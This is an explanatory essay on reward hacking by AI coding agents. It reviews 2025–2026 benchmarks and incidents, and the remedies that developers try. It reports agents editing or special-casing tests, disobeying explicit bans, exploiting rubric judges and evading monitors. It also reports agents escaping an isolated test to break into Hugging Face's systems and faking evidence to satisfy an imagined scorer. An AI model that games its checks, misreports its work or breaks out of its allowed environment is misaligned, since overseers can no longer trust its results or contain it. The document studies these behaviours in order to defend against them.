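In 2016, OpenAI's boat-racing program learned by trial and error to circle for points without finishing the race. Today's agents run on language models and can often read the code that scores them, and sometimes rewrite it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were gaming its tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also gives to human experts.

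*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions one of the tricks METR saw. The agent fooled the scoring software by replacing the function that tells a program the time. This is the same kind of reward tampering as putting the station clock forward.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn against using METR's cases to estimate how common gaming is, because the cases come from particular tasks and set-ups. Counting such cases is also error-prone, because a person or another AI model has to read the record of each run and judge whether a shortcut was legitimate. Several groups have since built tasks in which gaming is obvious.

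### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong and colleagues started from two collections of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained puzzles, and SWE-bench contains real bugs from open-source projects. Each task comes with tests that a correct program should pass. The researchers had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions, in one of two ways:

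- In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. If the instructions imply that the program should return 4, the test demands 5.
- In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a contradictory one joins it, so the program must return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

The agent could read and edit the tests and could submit up to ten times. Its instructions were to leave the tests unmodified, give the written specification priority, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so an agent that followed them should score zero.

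OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The tasks in both collections were meant to be impossible to pass honestly, so impossibility alone can't explain the gap. The SWE-bench agents had more tools and worked across many files, where a wrong test may also be harder to spot.

Zhong and colleagues found four methods that agents used to pass tests without doing the task. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called the program and changed the answer on the second call. The fourth method was to return an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with. On the conflicting tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5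 and o3 used all four methods.

The design assumes that nobody can pass without violating the instructions, but one of the paper's examples casts some doubt on this. The task is to fix a misleading error message so that it names the missing attribute. The original test checks the message for that attribute's name, and the added test checks for the name of the property that uses it. A helpful message could include both names and pass. Zhong and colleagues did discard altered tasks that the original solution could pass, but this would not catch tasks that a different reasonable solution could pass. Some of the 54 percent may therefore be honest work, though probably not much, given what the recorded runs contain.

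### Loopholes left on purpose

Roth, Samanta and colleagues instead left the task solvable, added a loophole, and had software record whether the agent used it. Their tasks are text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and negotiations. The agent can also browse a small file system, where it may find one of four things: the answer, the game's buggy source code, its opponent's private instructions, or a file that the opponent will read as part of its own instructions.

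Twelve models played 21 games. On average, they exploited a bug in 35 percent of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5 percent, opened an answer file in 13 percent and tampered with the opponent's instructions in 4 percent. The average rate across these four behaviors ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a game about splitting two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the file that its opponent would read and planned to add an instruction to accept any offer, even one of nothing.

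Whether all this counts as gaming is debatable. The instructions for Wordle state that the agent has access to the user's files and that opening them doesn't use up a turn, but they don't forbid opening them. Roth and colleagues concede that an agent might open one out of curiosity, but argue that the models' written reasoning often shows that they know what they are doing. For example, o3 wrote during a puzzle, "I can cheat by making direct moves".

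*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) later applied the idea to practical computer work instead of games. The researchers added a folder called "admin" to each of 89 programming and system administration tasks. The folder held the reference solution, the tests that would grade the agent, and a note describing both. They also varied what they told the agent. The table gives the share of runs in which each model opened or changed the planted files.

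| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unspecified vulnerabilities | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 percent | 59.8 percent | 16.3 percent |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 percent | 25.0 percent | 4.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 percent | 15.9 percent | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 percent | 17.4 percent | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 percent | 11.8 percent | 0 |

The middle column is the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a loophole would normally close it. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate was higher with the warning than without it. In one run, Gemini considered whether copying the reference solution was the kind of exploit the warning covered, and classified it as legitimate problem-solving.

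In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the scripts in the explicitly forbidden folder and then reasoned that the ban covered only reading them. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a less subtle case from a METR study, in which an Anthropic agent gamed its task even though the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni call their rates a lower bound because their software monitors only the planted files and would miss any other trick. But the rates may be too high in another respect, because the note in the folder explains what the files are for without telling the agent to leave them alone. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report to the user and offered to redo the task without them. The benchmark counts that run the same as one in which the agent copied the solution and said nothing.

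Gaming rates and model rankings also differ across the three benchmarks. The same researchers ran four of their five models on ImpossibleBench, where each gamed 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of gaming by coding agents, none of the four exceeded 2 percent. GLM-5.2 gamed most often of the four in the terminal tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. A developer therefore can't look up a single rate of gaming for a model before giving it work.

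### How 314 of 456 runs came to contain gaming

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) found gaming, including failed attempts, in 314 of 456 agent runs, or 69 percent. They picked the 456 from more than 31,000 public runs to test a system for detecting gaming, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often agents game tasks in general. They kept only runs with complete records on fixed versions of the tasks, and they deliberately included some in which somebody had prompted the agent to cheat.

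The 456 came from three collections. Two of these, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, together contain 31,482 runs but supplied only 62 of the gaming cases, or 0.2 percent of their runs. That figure isn't a reliable general rate either, because nobody labelled the runs that Zheng and colleagues left out.

The collection is more useful as a record of how agents game realistic tasks. In one case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. It submitted an invalid proof with a setting that switched off the central check, and received full marks. In another, an agent had to work out which records in a telecoms dataset belonged together. It found the task's public source files, downloaded the correct groupings and submitted them. A different agent solved the same task honestly and got the same reward.

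Both graders ran separately from the agent, in an environment it could not alter. The Lean agent could still change the check, because the files it was supposed to submit included the setting that controlled it. In the telecoms case the agent's answer was correct, but the grader could not detect how the agent had got it.

### Tests that spilled into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The company had removed some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and had tried to cut them off from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

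The agents seem to have been trying to raise their test score. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's later technical report also classes the episode as reward hacking, in which the agents looked for the answers online to avoid doing the work.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a somewhat different motive. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined some 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither suggests they had any other use for Hugging Face's systems.

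About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the intrusion. Most had started looking for a way to cheat because their ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR also found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They did not simply submit them, because they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer and reject any that did not come from the intended flaw, which in credit default swap (CDS) terms is a cause test. Much of their later effort went into appearing to meet this test. OpenAI had not included one, so the agents could have passed without the pretence. ISDA hoped that doubt about the committee's ruling would deter funds from arranging defaults. Doubt about the scorer instead led these agents, which had far less to lose than a fund, to attempt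 a more elaborate deception.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the library, copied it and received full reward, which made similar conduct more likely in future. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gained control of the underlying system, changed the time there and was rewarded. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the break-in.

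The bare test conditions probably made the models more likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI reports that this tendency during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would do this for a customer.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company later found a fourth case, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more.

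These cases fit the pattern of specification gaming less well. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. They too were trying to reach the assigned goal, but they seem to have been attempting the task as set, against the wrong targets, rather than looking for a way around it.

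In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a belief that it was cut off from the world can't explain these actions.

### When honest success is unlikely

According to the inequality at the start of this account, arranging an event is worthwhile when (1 − p)(1 − q)L exceeds k. For an AI agent, L is the value of a pass, p is the chance of passing honestly, q is the chance that the grader rejects a gamed pass, and k is the cost of gaming. Gaming should therefore be more common when honest success is unlikely.

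Agents mostly game the check more when the task is harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues made three of their games harder in steps, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. For most of the five models they tested, gaming rose with each step. In the terminal tasks, agents also opened the planted files more often on tasks that models took a long time to solve.

OpenAI's figures show a much stronger effect. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

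Difficulty may also lead to gaming in a way the inequality leaves out, because an agent with a hard task keeps going for longer and has more time to come across a loophole. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it allowed them more reasoning. The evidence from the timing of gaming is mixed. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through, after a good deal of honest work, as one would expect if agents cheat once they are stuck. In the terminal tasks, however, half of the agents that opened the planted files did so in the first quarter of the run, when many of them were probably just looking around and didn't yet know whether the task was hard.

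### When the check is within reach

Roth, Samanta and colleagues also varied how well they hid the answer to a Wordle game. At the easiest level, the instructions told the agent where to find the file containing the answer. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among many decoys. Gaming fell steadily as the answer became harder to get. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 always opened the file when they knew where it was, and never did when they would have had to look for it.

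This fits the idea that a higher k discourages gaming, but the experiment counts agents as honest whether they chose not to search or searched and failed. GPT-5's results on ImpossibleBench are similarly ambiguous. It mostly passed the one-off tests by recognising them and returning the wrong answer they required. That method fails when two tests require different answers to the same question, and GPT-5 gamed fewer of those tasks, either because it was less willing to or less able to.

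Gaming depends heavily on what the agent can access. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought successful gaming close to zero. Zheng and colleagues examined the gamed runs in their collection to see which standard precautions would have made each exploit impossible. For exploits that depend on seeing hidden answers or interfering with the scoring, running the grader in a separate environment would have prevented the exploit in 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks. It would not have prevented agents from exploiting graders that award a pass when something crashes, or criteria too weak to distinguish a solution from a shortcut.

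Gaming also takes less effort once an agent has done it. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the answer file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive". A simpler explanation is that finding the file takes effort only the first time, after which k is close to zero. Another possibility is that the agents that cheat once are the ones most inclined to cheat.

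### What the inequality gets wrong

Raising the stakes had only a marginal effect on gaming in an experiment by Roth, Samanta and colleagues, although a larger payoff might be expected to encourage it. They told some agents simply to win, promised others rewards and punishments, and told a third group that another model would replace them if they lost. The Claude and Gemini models gamed less under pressure. Perhaps a threat in the instructions doesn't change the objective a model pursues, or perhaps it makes the model more likely to treat the task as a test.

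The inequality also predicts far more gaming than occurred. In the terminal tasks, opening a folder took almost no effort and the agent had no reason to expect a penalty, so the inequality predicts gaming on any task where honest success was less than certain. Yet when given no warning, the five models did not open the files in between 52 and 77 percent of runs. Some of those agents may never have noticed the folder. But an explicit ban reduced the rate of opening the files to zero for three models, even though it made the answers no less useful and no harder to open.

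Something like conscience, which the inequality leaves out, seems to affect how often agents cheat. Suppose that a pass is worth 1, that gaming always succeeds, and that its only drawback is a reluctance to cheat, which varies from run to run and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2. The agent then games in (1 − p)/2 of runs, where p is its chance of succeeding honestly. That is 5 percent of runs when p is 90 percent, and 45 percent when p is 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they make gaming rise gradually with difficulty, as it does in the experiments. Under the original inequality, every agent would cheat as soon as cheating had the higher expected value. If this account is right, a ban works by increasing the reluctance. The reluctance may not last, however, because OpenAI's training runs suggest that rewarding successful cheating weakens it.

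### Whether stronger models game more

The inequality does not clearly predict how capability affects gaming. A stronger model is more likely to succeed honestly, so it has less to gain from gaming. But it is also better at finding loopholes and getting past the grader, so gaming takes less effort and is more likely to work.

The evidence on whether stronger models game more is also mixed. Zhong and colleagues report that stronger models generally gamed ImpossibleBench more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 gamed it less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the text games, the correlation between how often a model gamed and how often it won honestly is only about 0.3 across the 12 models, and below 0.1 without Gemma 4, the weakest player. The two models that performed best for their level of gaming, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were among those that gamed least. In the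 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between the two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

The 2026 models scored 78 to 100 percent on ImpossibleBench, higher than GPT-5 did a year earlier. This is weak evidence that gaming grows with capability, because Roth and colleagues used samples of 100 tasks and did not say which version of the tests or instructions they had chosen, and small changes in wording affect the results considerably.

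Capability more clearly affects which checks an agent can reach. All the planted loopholes were a few files away from the agent's starting point, and weaker models still missed some of them. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face intrusion to an internal research model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. That model used previously unknown software flaws to reach material outside its isolated environment, on another company's servers.

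## 2025–2026: writing success criteria and rubrics for capable agents

Developers can redraft a success criterion much as ISDA redrafted its contracts. Suppose a shop's monthly report crashes on customer 417 because it divides each customer's spending by their number of orders, and the database lists no orders for this customer. The orders exist, but the import program drops any dated February 29. The shop asks an AI agent to fix the bug, and the success criterion is "all tests pass". One test runs the report for customer 417 and checks that it finishes.

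An agent that can edit the tests can delete that one. In the inequality (1 − p)(1 − q)L > k, suppose a pass is worth 100 points (L) and honest work has an 80 percent chance of passing (p). Nobody checks for deleted tests, so the chance of being caught (q) is zero, and deleting one takes perhaps 1 point of effort (k). Gaming therefore adds an expected 20 points for 1 point of effort. These figures are invented, but they help show what each change to the criterion does.

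### Banning particular acts

The obvious redraft forbids editing the tests or hard-coding their answers. Credit contracts also rely on precise thresholds, and Hovnanian planned to miss a payment of $1.04 million because the threshold was $1 million. The shop's agent can similarly stay within its rules by making the report print zero for any customer without orders. The test passes, but the figures for customer 417 are wrong. If this takes 2 points of effort, gaming still adds 18 points after subtracting that effort, compared with 19 before the redraft.

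Zhong and colleagues compared four versions of the instructions for their contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks. All four told agents not to modify the tests, which the agents could not have done anyway because they had no tools for editing files. With the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and o3 gamed more than 85 percent of the tasks. The strictest version also told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape their code to fit it. With that version, GPT-5's rate fell from as much as 92 percent to 1 percent, and o3's fell to 33 percent. Wording mattered much less on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 gamed 66 percent with a loose version and 54 percent with the strict one.

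Agents also do things their instructions forbid. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with defective tests, some of which rejected correct answers. A written policy prohibited hard-coding outputs and editing the tests. Over 360 runs, the policy cut hard-coding from 50 cases to 12, but test edits fell only from 35 to 23. Some of those edits may have been attempts to fix a faulty test, since Gomez counted an edit as gaming even if the agent's program was correct.

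In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up software sometimes faked a missing component. A rule against faking components made it less common, but some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. The samples were small. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that asking for valid work reduced gaming of machine-learning tasks by only 6 percentage points, from a rate above 50 percent.

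Software can enforce some bans outright. Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, which worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, a model that had mostly gamed tasks by editing the tests. Read-only access did not stop agents from writing code that recognised each test.

### Asking what caused the pass

The shop could instead count a pass only if the patch repairs the fault behind the crash. This is the software version of the Credit Deterioration Requirement, under which a missed payment counts only if it has a financial cause or consequence. ISDA conceded that a committee can only infer the cause of a default. Checking a patch is easier because the grader can rerun the repaired program on different inputs.

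*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps with security flaws in real programs. The usual test reruns one input known to crash the program and passes the patch if the program no longer crashes. In one case, a Ruby interpreter crashed because its compiler had packed a list of arguments wrongly. An agent added a check at the point of the crash and passed. The compiler still packed the arguments wrongly, so a similar command could cause the same memory error, and others could silently produce wrong results.

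Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks in which the bug is outside the functions involved in the crash. Their grader tries many other crashing inputs, then checks that the program still behaves correctly on ordinary ones. The top three agents passed over 97 percent of tasks under the usual check, 75 to 82 percent with the extra crashing inputs, and about half when the program also had to behave correctly on ordinary inputs.

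These figures give a rough value for q. About 47 of every 100 patches passed the usual check but were faulty, and the extra crashing inputs caught 15 to 22 of those 47, or roughly a third to a half. Many of the faulty patches were probably honest mistakes, but a grader still has to reject them.

A rejection rate in that range would make the shop's problem worse. Suppose 80 percent of honest attempts stop the crash, but only 50 percent repair the import program. Requiring the repair lowers p to 0.5, so the agent has more to gain from a workaround. If the grader rejects 40 percent of workarounds, gaming adds a net 28 points, up from 18. The cause test reduces the gain from gaming only if the grader rejects more than 60 percent of workarounds, and eliminates it only at 96 percent or above. Checks on ordinary behaviour can come much closer to 96 percent. For example, the shop's grader could catch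 a printed zero by comparing the report with the original orders.

Tests can detect this kind of patch if they target the fault itself. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 short repairs that no agent had managed. In 10 of them, the best agents had mostly treated the symptom or misjudged how far the repair should reach. In one task, the resolution of a saved chart doubled whenever a program reloaded it. An agent changed the display code in four files, but the correct repair took three lines in the code that saves the chart. The agent's patch passed the tests it had written itself but failed the official ones.

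Those tasks were chosen because agents had failed them, and ordinary tests often do better than those results suggest. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) examined 50 patches that had passed their tests and found that 43 behaved like the human developer's patch. The other seven missed part of what the developer intended.

A drafter also has to decide which causes of a success should count. On an older set of security tasks, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled a developer's published fix, which suggests that the agents remembered it. A remembered fix would satisfy the shop but not someone measuring the agent's skill. To tell whether an agent remembered a fix or worked it out, a grader might have to look at how the agent worked, and an agent that expects this can fake the evidence, as the agents that broke into Hugging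 Face tried to do.

### Keeping the checks out of reach

An agent that can read the grader's extra checks can satisfy each one separately, for example by typing in the missing orders for the customers the checks mention. So the next draft keeps most of the checks on a separate machine and shows the agent only a few examples. The credit market could never put the triggering event out of a company's reach in this way, because a company can always miss its own payments.

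*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Agents have 4 to 18 hours. When an agent submits its work, the benchmark takes only the files the task asked for and tests them offline on hidden cases, using its own clean copy of the source code and the checks.

Cole and colleagues found attempts to game the task in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3 percent) by 14 models. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. One model tried to hide some of its changes by editing the tool that collects them, but later undid the edit. Another tried and failed to guess the random numbers behind the hidden cases. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit, mostly by returning stored copies of public example designs, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

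This is good evidence that a separate grader blocks tampering, but weaker evidence that it discourages agents from trying, because the tasks are unusual in other ways. They give credit for partial work and have no pass mark, so an agent has less to gain from a trick that would get it past a threshold. The researchers also told agents to cheat on each candidate task, sometimes giving them the grader's source code, to find loopholes before anyone used the task. Only 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed the automated checks made it into the benchmark, and few developers will check a bug-fix task that thoroughly.

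For the shop, suppose hidden checks raise the loss from a workaround to 10 points and its chance of rejection to 90 percent. Gaming then adds 5 points and subtracts 10, so it is no longer worthwhile.

Hidden cases also catch honest mistakes, which seem to be much more common. Agents scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples they could see. About one software submission in seven passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues asked the models to predict their scores on the hidden cases, and the predictions were on average 21 points too high. Telling agents to check their work more carefully did not help in a follow-up experiment, probably because they checked it against the same visible examples.

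Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test also made agents worse at ordinary tasks, while read-only tests restored their performance. Showing some cases and hiding others, as Cole and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise.

Even a perfectly protected grader checks only what somebody thought to test. The shop's agent could make the import program accept any date, including February 30, and the repair would pass if no hidden test included an impossible date. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that they asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer saved the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated them on each request.

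Krentsel and colleagues point out that the requirements never stated that a store must keep what is put in it, and that the test data did not resemble what real customers would supply. Fixing one fault would not fix the other. They argue that nobody can certify that such gaps are closed in a changing world, and they connect this with the economics of incomplete contracts, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had done. They recommend monitoring the software after release and revising the criteria when it does something its users reject.

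### Rubrics and the models that apply them

The shop might cover some of what its tests miss by having another model review the patch against a rubric. The reviewer could award up to 40 extra points for rejecting invalid dates, keeping the code readable and explaining the change. A model judge has no CDS position to favour, unlike some members of the Determinations Committees, but an agent can learn its weaknesses.

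*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these weaknesses with RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers in which one answer is good and the other has a deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing step in the argument. In the legal and policy questions, the two answers are about the same length, so a judge can't succeed by length alone. Eight reward models, which score answers during training, preferred the good answer between 67.5 and 84.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These are fairly small open models, and the largest was not the best.

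The averages overstate how reliable the judges would be against gaming, because an agent can concentrate on whatever fools its judge most easily. One model preferred the good answer 74 percent of the time overall, but only 21 percent when the flawed answer had dropped a necessary caveat. Suppose the shop's reviewer had the same weaknesses and p was still 0.5. With 40 points at stake, gaming would add about 5 points if the reviewer caught 74 percent of flaws, but about 16 if the agent stuck to dropping caveats and the reviewer caught only 21 percent.

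Liu and colleagues also found a way to make a judge less sensitive to known flaws without retraining it. This improved its results on the targeted flaws by 21 percentage points, but somebody has to identify the flaws first.

How soon an agent finds a weakness depends partly on whether ordinary training happens to encourage the behaviour that exploits it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases and trained a small model against them. On one set of tasks, the model began exploiting a preference for certain words after about 116 training steps, but took about 478 to exploit a preference for answers that praise themselves. The favoured words already appeared slightly more often in good answers, so ordinary training encouraged them, while self-praise appeared more often in bad ones.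 In two of the eight combinations of bias and task, the model never found the bias. After training with the self-praise bias, the model scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without the bias.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from errors in the rubric. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions while a second model scored its answers, and three leading models then checked the scores. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39 percent of newly earned credit on medical questions early in training and 65 percent by the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a claim the answer only implied. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed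 between 15 and 21 percent.

The stronger judge did not solve the other problem. Using the rubric, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of medical questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight went to answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 percent for being correct or leaving something out.

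The checkers are models too and may be biased against long answers, but they also found more false claims in the trained model's work. The model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, kept rising throughout. That is less reassuring than it looks, because about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards answers for including content.

Two other proposals try to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. It measures gaming by the growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. If both judges apply the same rubric, that gap can't reveal a missing criterion, and removing other criteria can't supply it. *RubricArmor* (2026) targets flaws in the rubric itself, which it aims to repair before training starts.

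The shop should therefore deduct points for bad behaviour as well as award them for good, and use tests wherever it can. A reviewer may give credit to a patch because its notes mention invalid dates, even if the code doesn't handle them. Running the program with February 30 as input shows how it handles that date.

### A way to report that the task is impossible

If the February 29 orders were already missing from the supplier's file, no patch could recover them. Every draft so far rewards only a pass, so an honest agent would get nothing. Lenders faced a similar incentive once their protection stopped paying out on restructuring.

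Zhong and colleagues had told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but gave them no way to end a run. They therefore added a phrase that agents could use to end the run and flag the task for a person. On the contradictory tasks, this cut GPT-5's rate of gaming from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's gaming much less.

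Gomez tested a similar channel with and without the written policy. The table gives the share of runs in which agents gamed the task.

| | No policy | Policy against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | 23.6 percent | 9.7 percent |
| Reporting channel | 15.0 percent | 5.3 percent |

With both remedies, six of the eight models stopped gaming entirely, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gamed more with either remedy alone than with neither. Agents solved about as many problems as before, so they were not using the channel to avoid work. They correctly identified the defect in 99.4 percent of their reports. The experiment covered only nine problems, and Gomez had left out six models that already rarely gamed them.

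Neither experiment rewarded agents for reporting. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face break-in lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its causes, according to Gomez, and proposes rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. The right reward for a report depends on how well the other checks work. When a task is impossible, p is zero, so gaming is worth (1 − q)L − k. If the shop's grader rejects only 40 percent of workarounds and each workaround subtracts 2 points, gaming is worth 58 points, and an honest report would have to earn more than that to be the better choice. But an honest attempt at the solvable version of the bug earns only 50 points on average, so with that reward the agent would do better to call every bug impossible.

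With the hidden checks, gaming an impossible task earns no points, so a reward of 10 points for a report is enough. The agent would still try any bug it had more than a 10 percent chance of fixing. The shop could safely offer a larger reward if someone confirmed each report first.

The wording can also call for as much of the job as possible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes rules for coding agents that ban particular tricks and require an agent facing contradictory tests to follow the specification faithfully and report the conflict. Under such wording, the shop's agent could repair whatever it can and list the orders that somebody must request from the supplier.

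### Training the agent differently

A developer can also change the agent itself, which ISDA could hardly do with a hedge fund. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models trained on programming tasks with exploitable tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to game the tests, and then also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious people. The most reliable remedy was to tell the models during training that gaming was acceptable. They still gamed the tests, but did not develop the wider misconduct.

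This counterintuitive remedy plausibly works because a model that cheats when it thinks cheating is wrong may become more willing to do other things it thinks are wrong, whereas a model with permission to cheat learns only a way to pass tests.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. By the end of training, the models that had learned to game did so almost every time. In one follow-up test, a model acting as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In this and other tests, models that had learned to game misbehaved more, but those whose instructions had permitted gaming behaved about as well as models that never learned to game. Another group found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested.

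Attempts to teach the same idea before a model learned to game did not work. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described gaming as a helpful way to expose faulty tests. Its statements about gaming became favourable, but once it had learned to game, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents.

Giving a model permission to misbehave during training may also hide the misconduct without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour, with instructions that made the behaviour seem acceptable. The models answered ordinary questions normally but misbehaved when a prompt resembled those instructions, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when models trained on their own answers, which is closer to how Anthropic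 trains its models.

None of this makes gaming less profitable. Permission doesn't change p, q, L or k, and it probably removes some of the agent's reluctance, so an agent trained this way might still delete the shop's test. Models trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes showed no such rise in misconduct. Good criteria therefore matter more in training than in a single job, because they determine what the agent learns to do elsewhere.

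### Where the comparison with credit contracts fails

Protection sellers had to pay on Codere and iHeart, but a developer who finds that an agent gamed a pass can cancel it, as Cole and colleagues did, because the agent cannot sue to collect its reward. Exact wording therefore matters less when a developer is only measuring an agent. In training, cancelling the score afterwards may be too late, because the reward has already changed the model. Developers also have their own reasons to be predictable. In Gomez's experiment, gaming was close to zero on comparable problems whose tests were correct, so a grader that unexpectedly rejects good work may provoke the gaming it was supposed to prevent.

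Developers can also read every command an agent runs, which gives them much better evidence than the Determinations Committee usually has. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a fairly small model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed four cases of gaming. All four occurred on the same faulty task, and repairing it would have removed them.

A monitor that reads an agent's entire record can still miss gaming. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for gaming in records of agents' work. They caught 86 to 89 percent of it on short puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent wrote code that contradicted its instructions and said it was preserving "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this explanation. Training the agent against such a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, as happened with the apple-collecting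 agents, so it is safer to use the monitor's findings to repair the tasks.

The most important difference between a model and GSO is that a model may follow the intent of its instructions. The rewording that took GPT-5 from 92 percent to 1 percent did not change the tests or the reward for passing them, so under the inequality it should have had no effect. A sentence asking GSO to respect the purpose of its contracts would have done very little. Developers should therefore state plainly what they want as well as defend the grader, although the results from BaitBench and the Gemini models show that some agents will mostly ignore such statements. Unlike GSO, agents also fail by sincerely believing that bad work is good, and incentives do not correct that.

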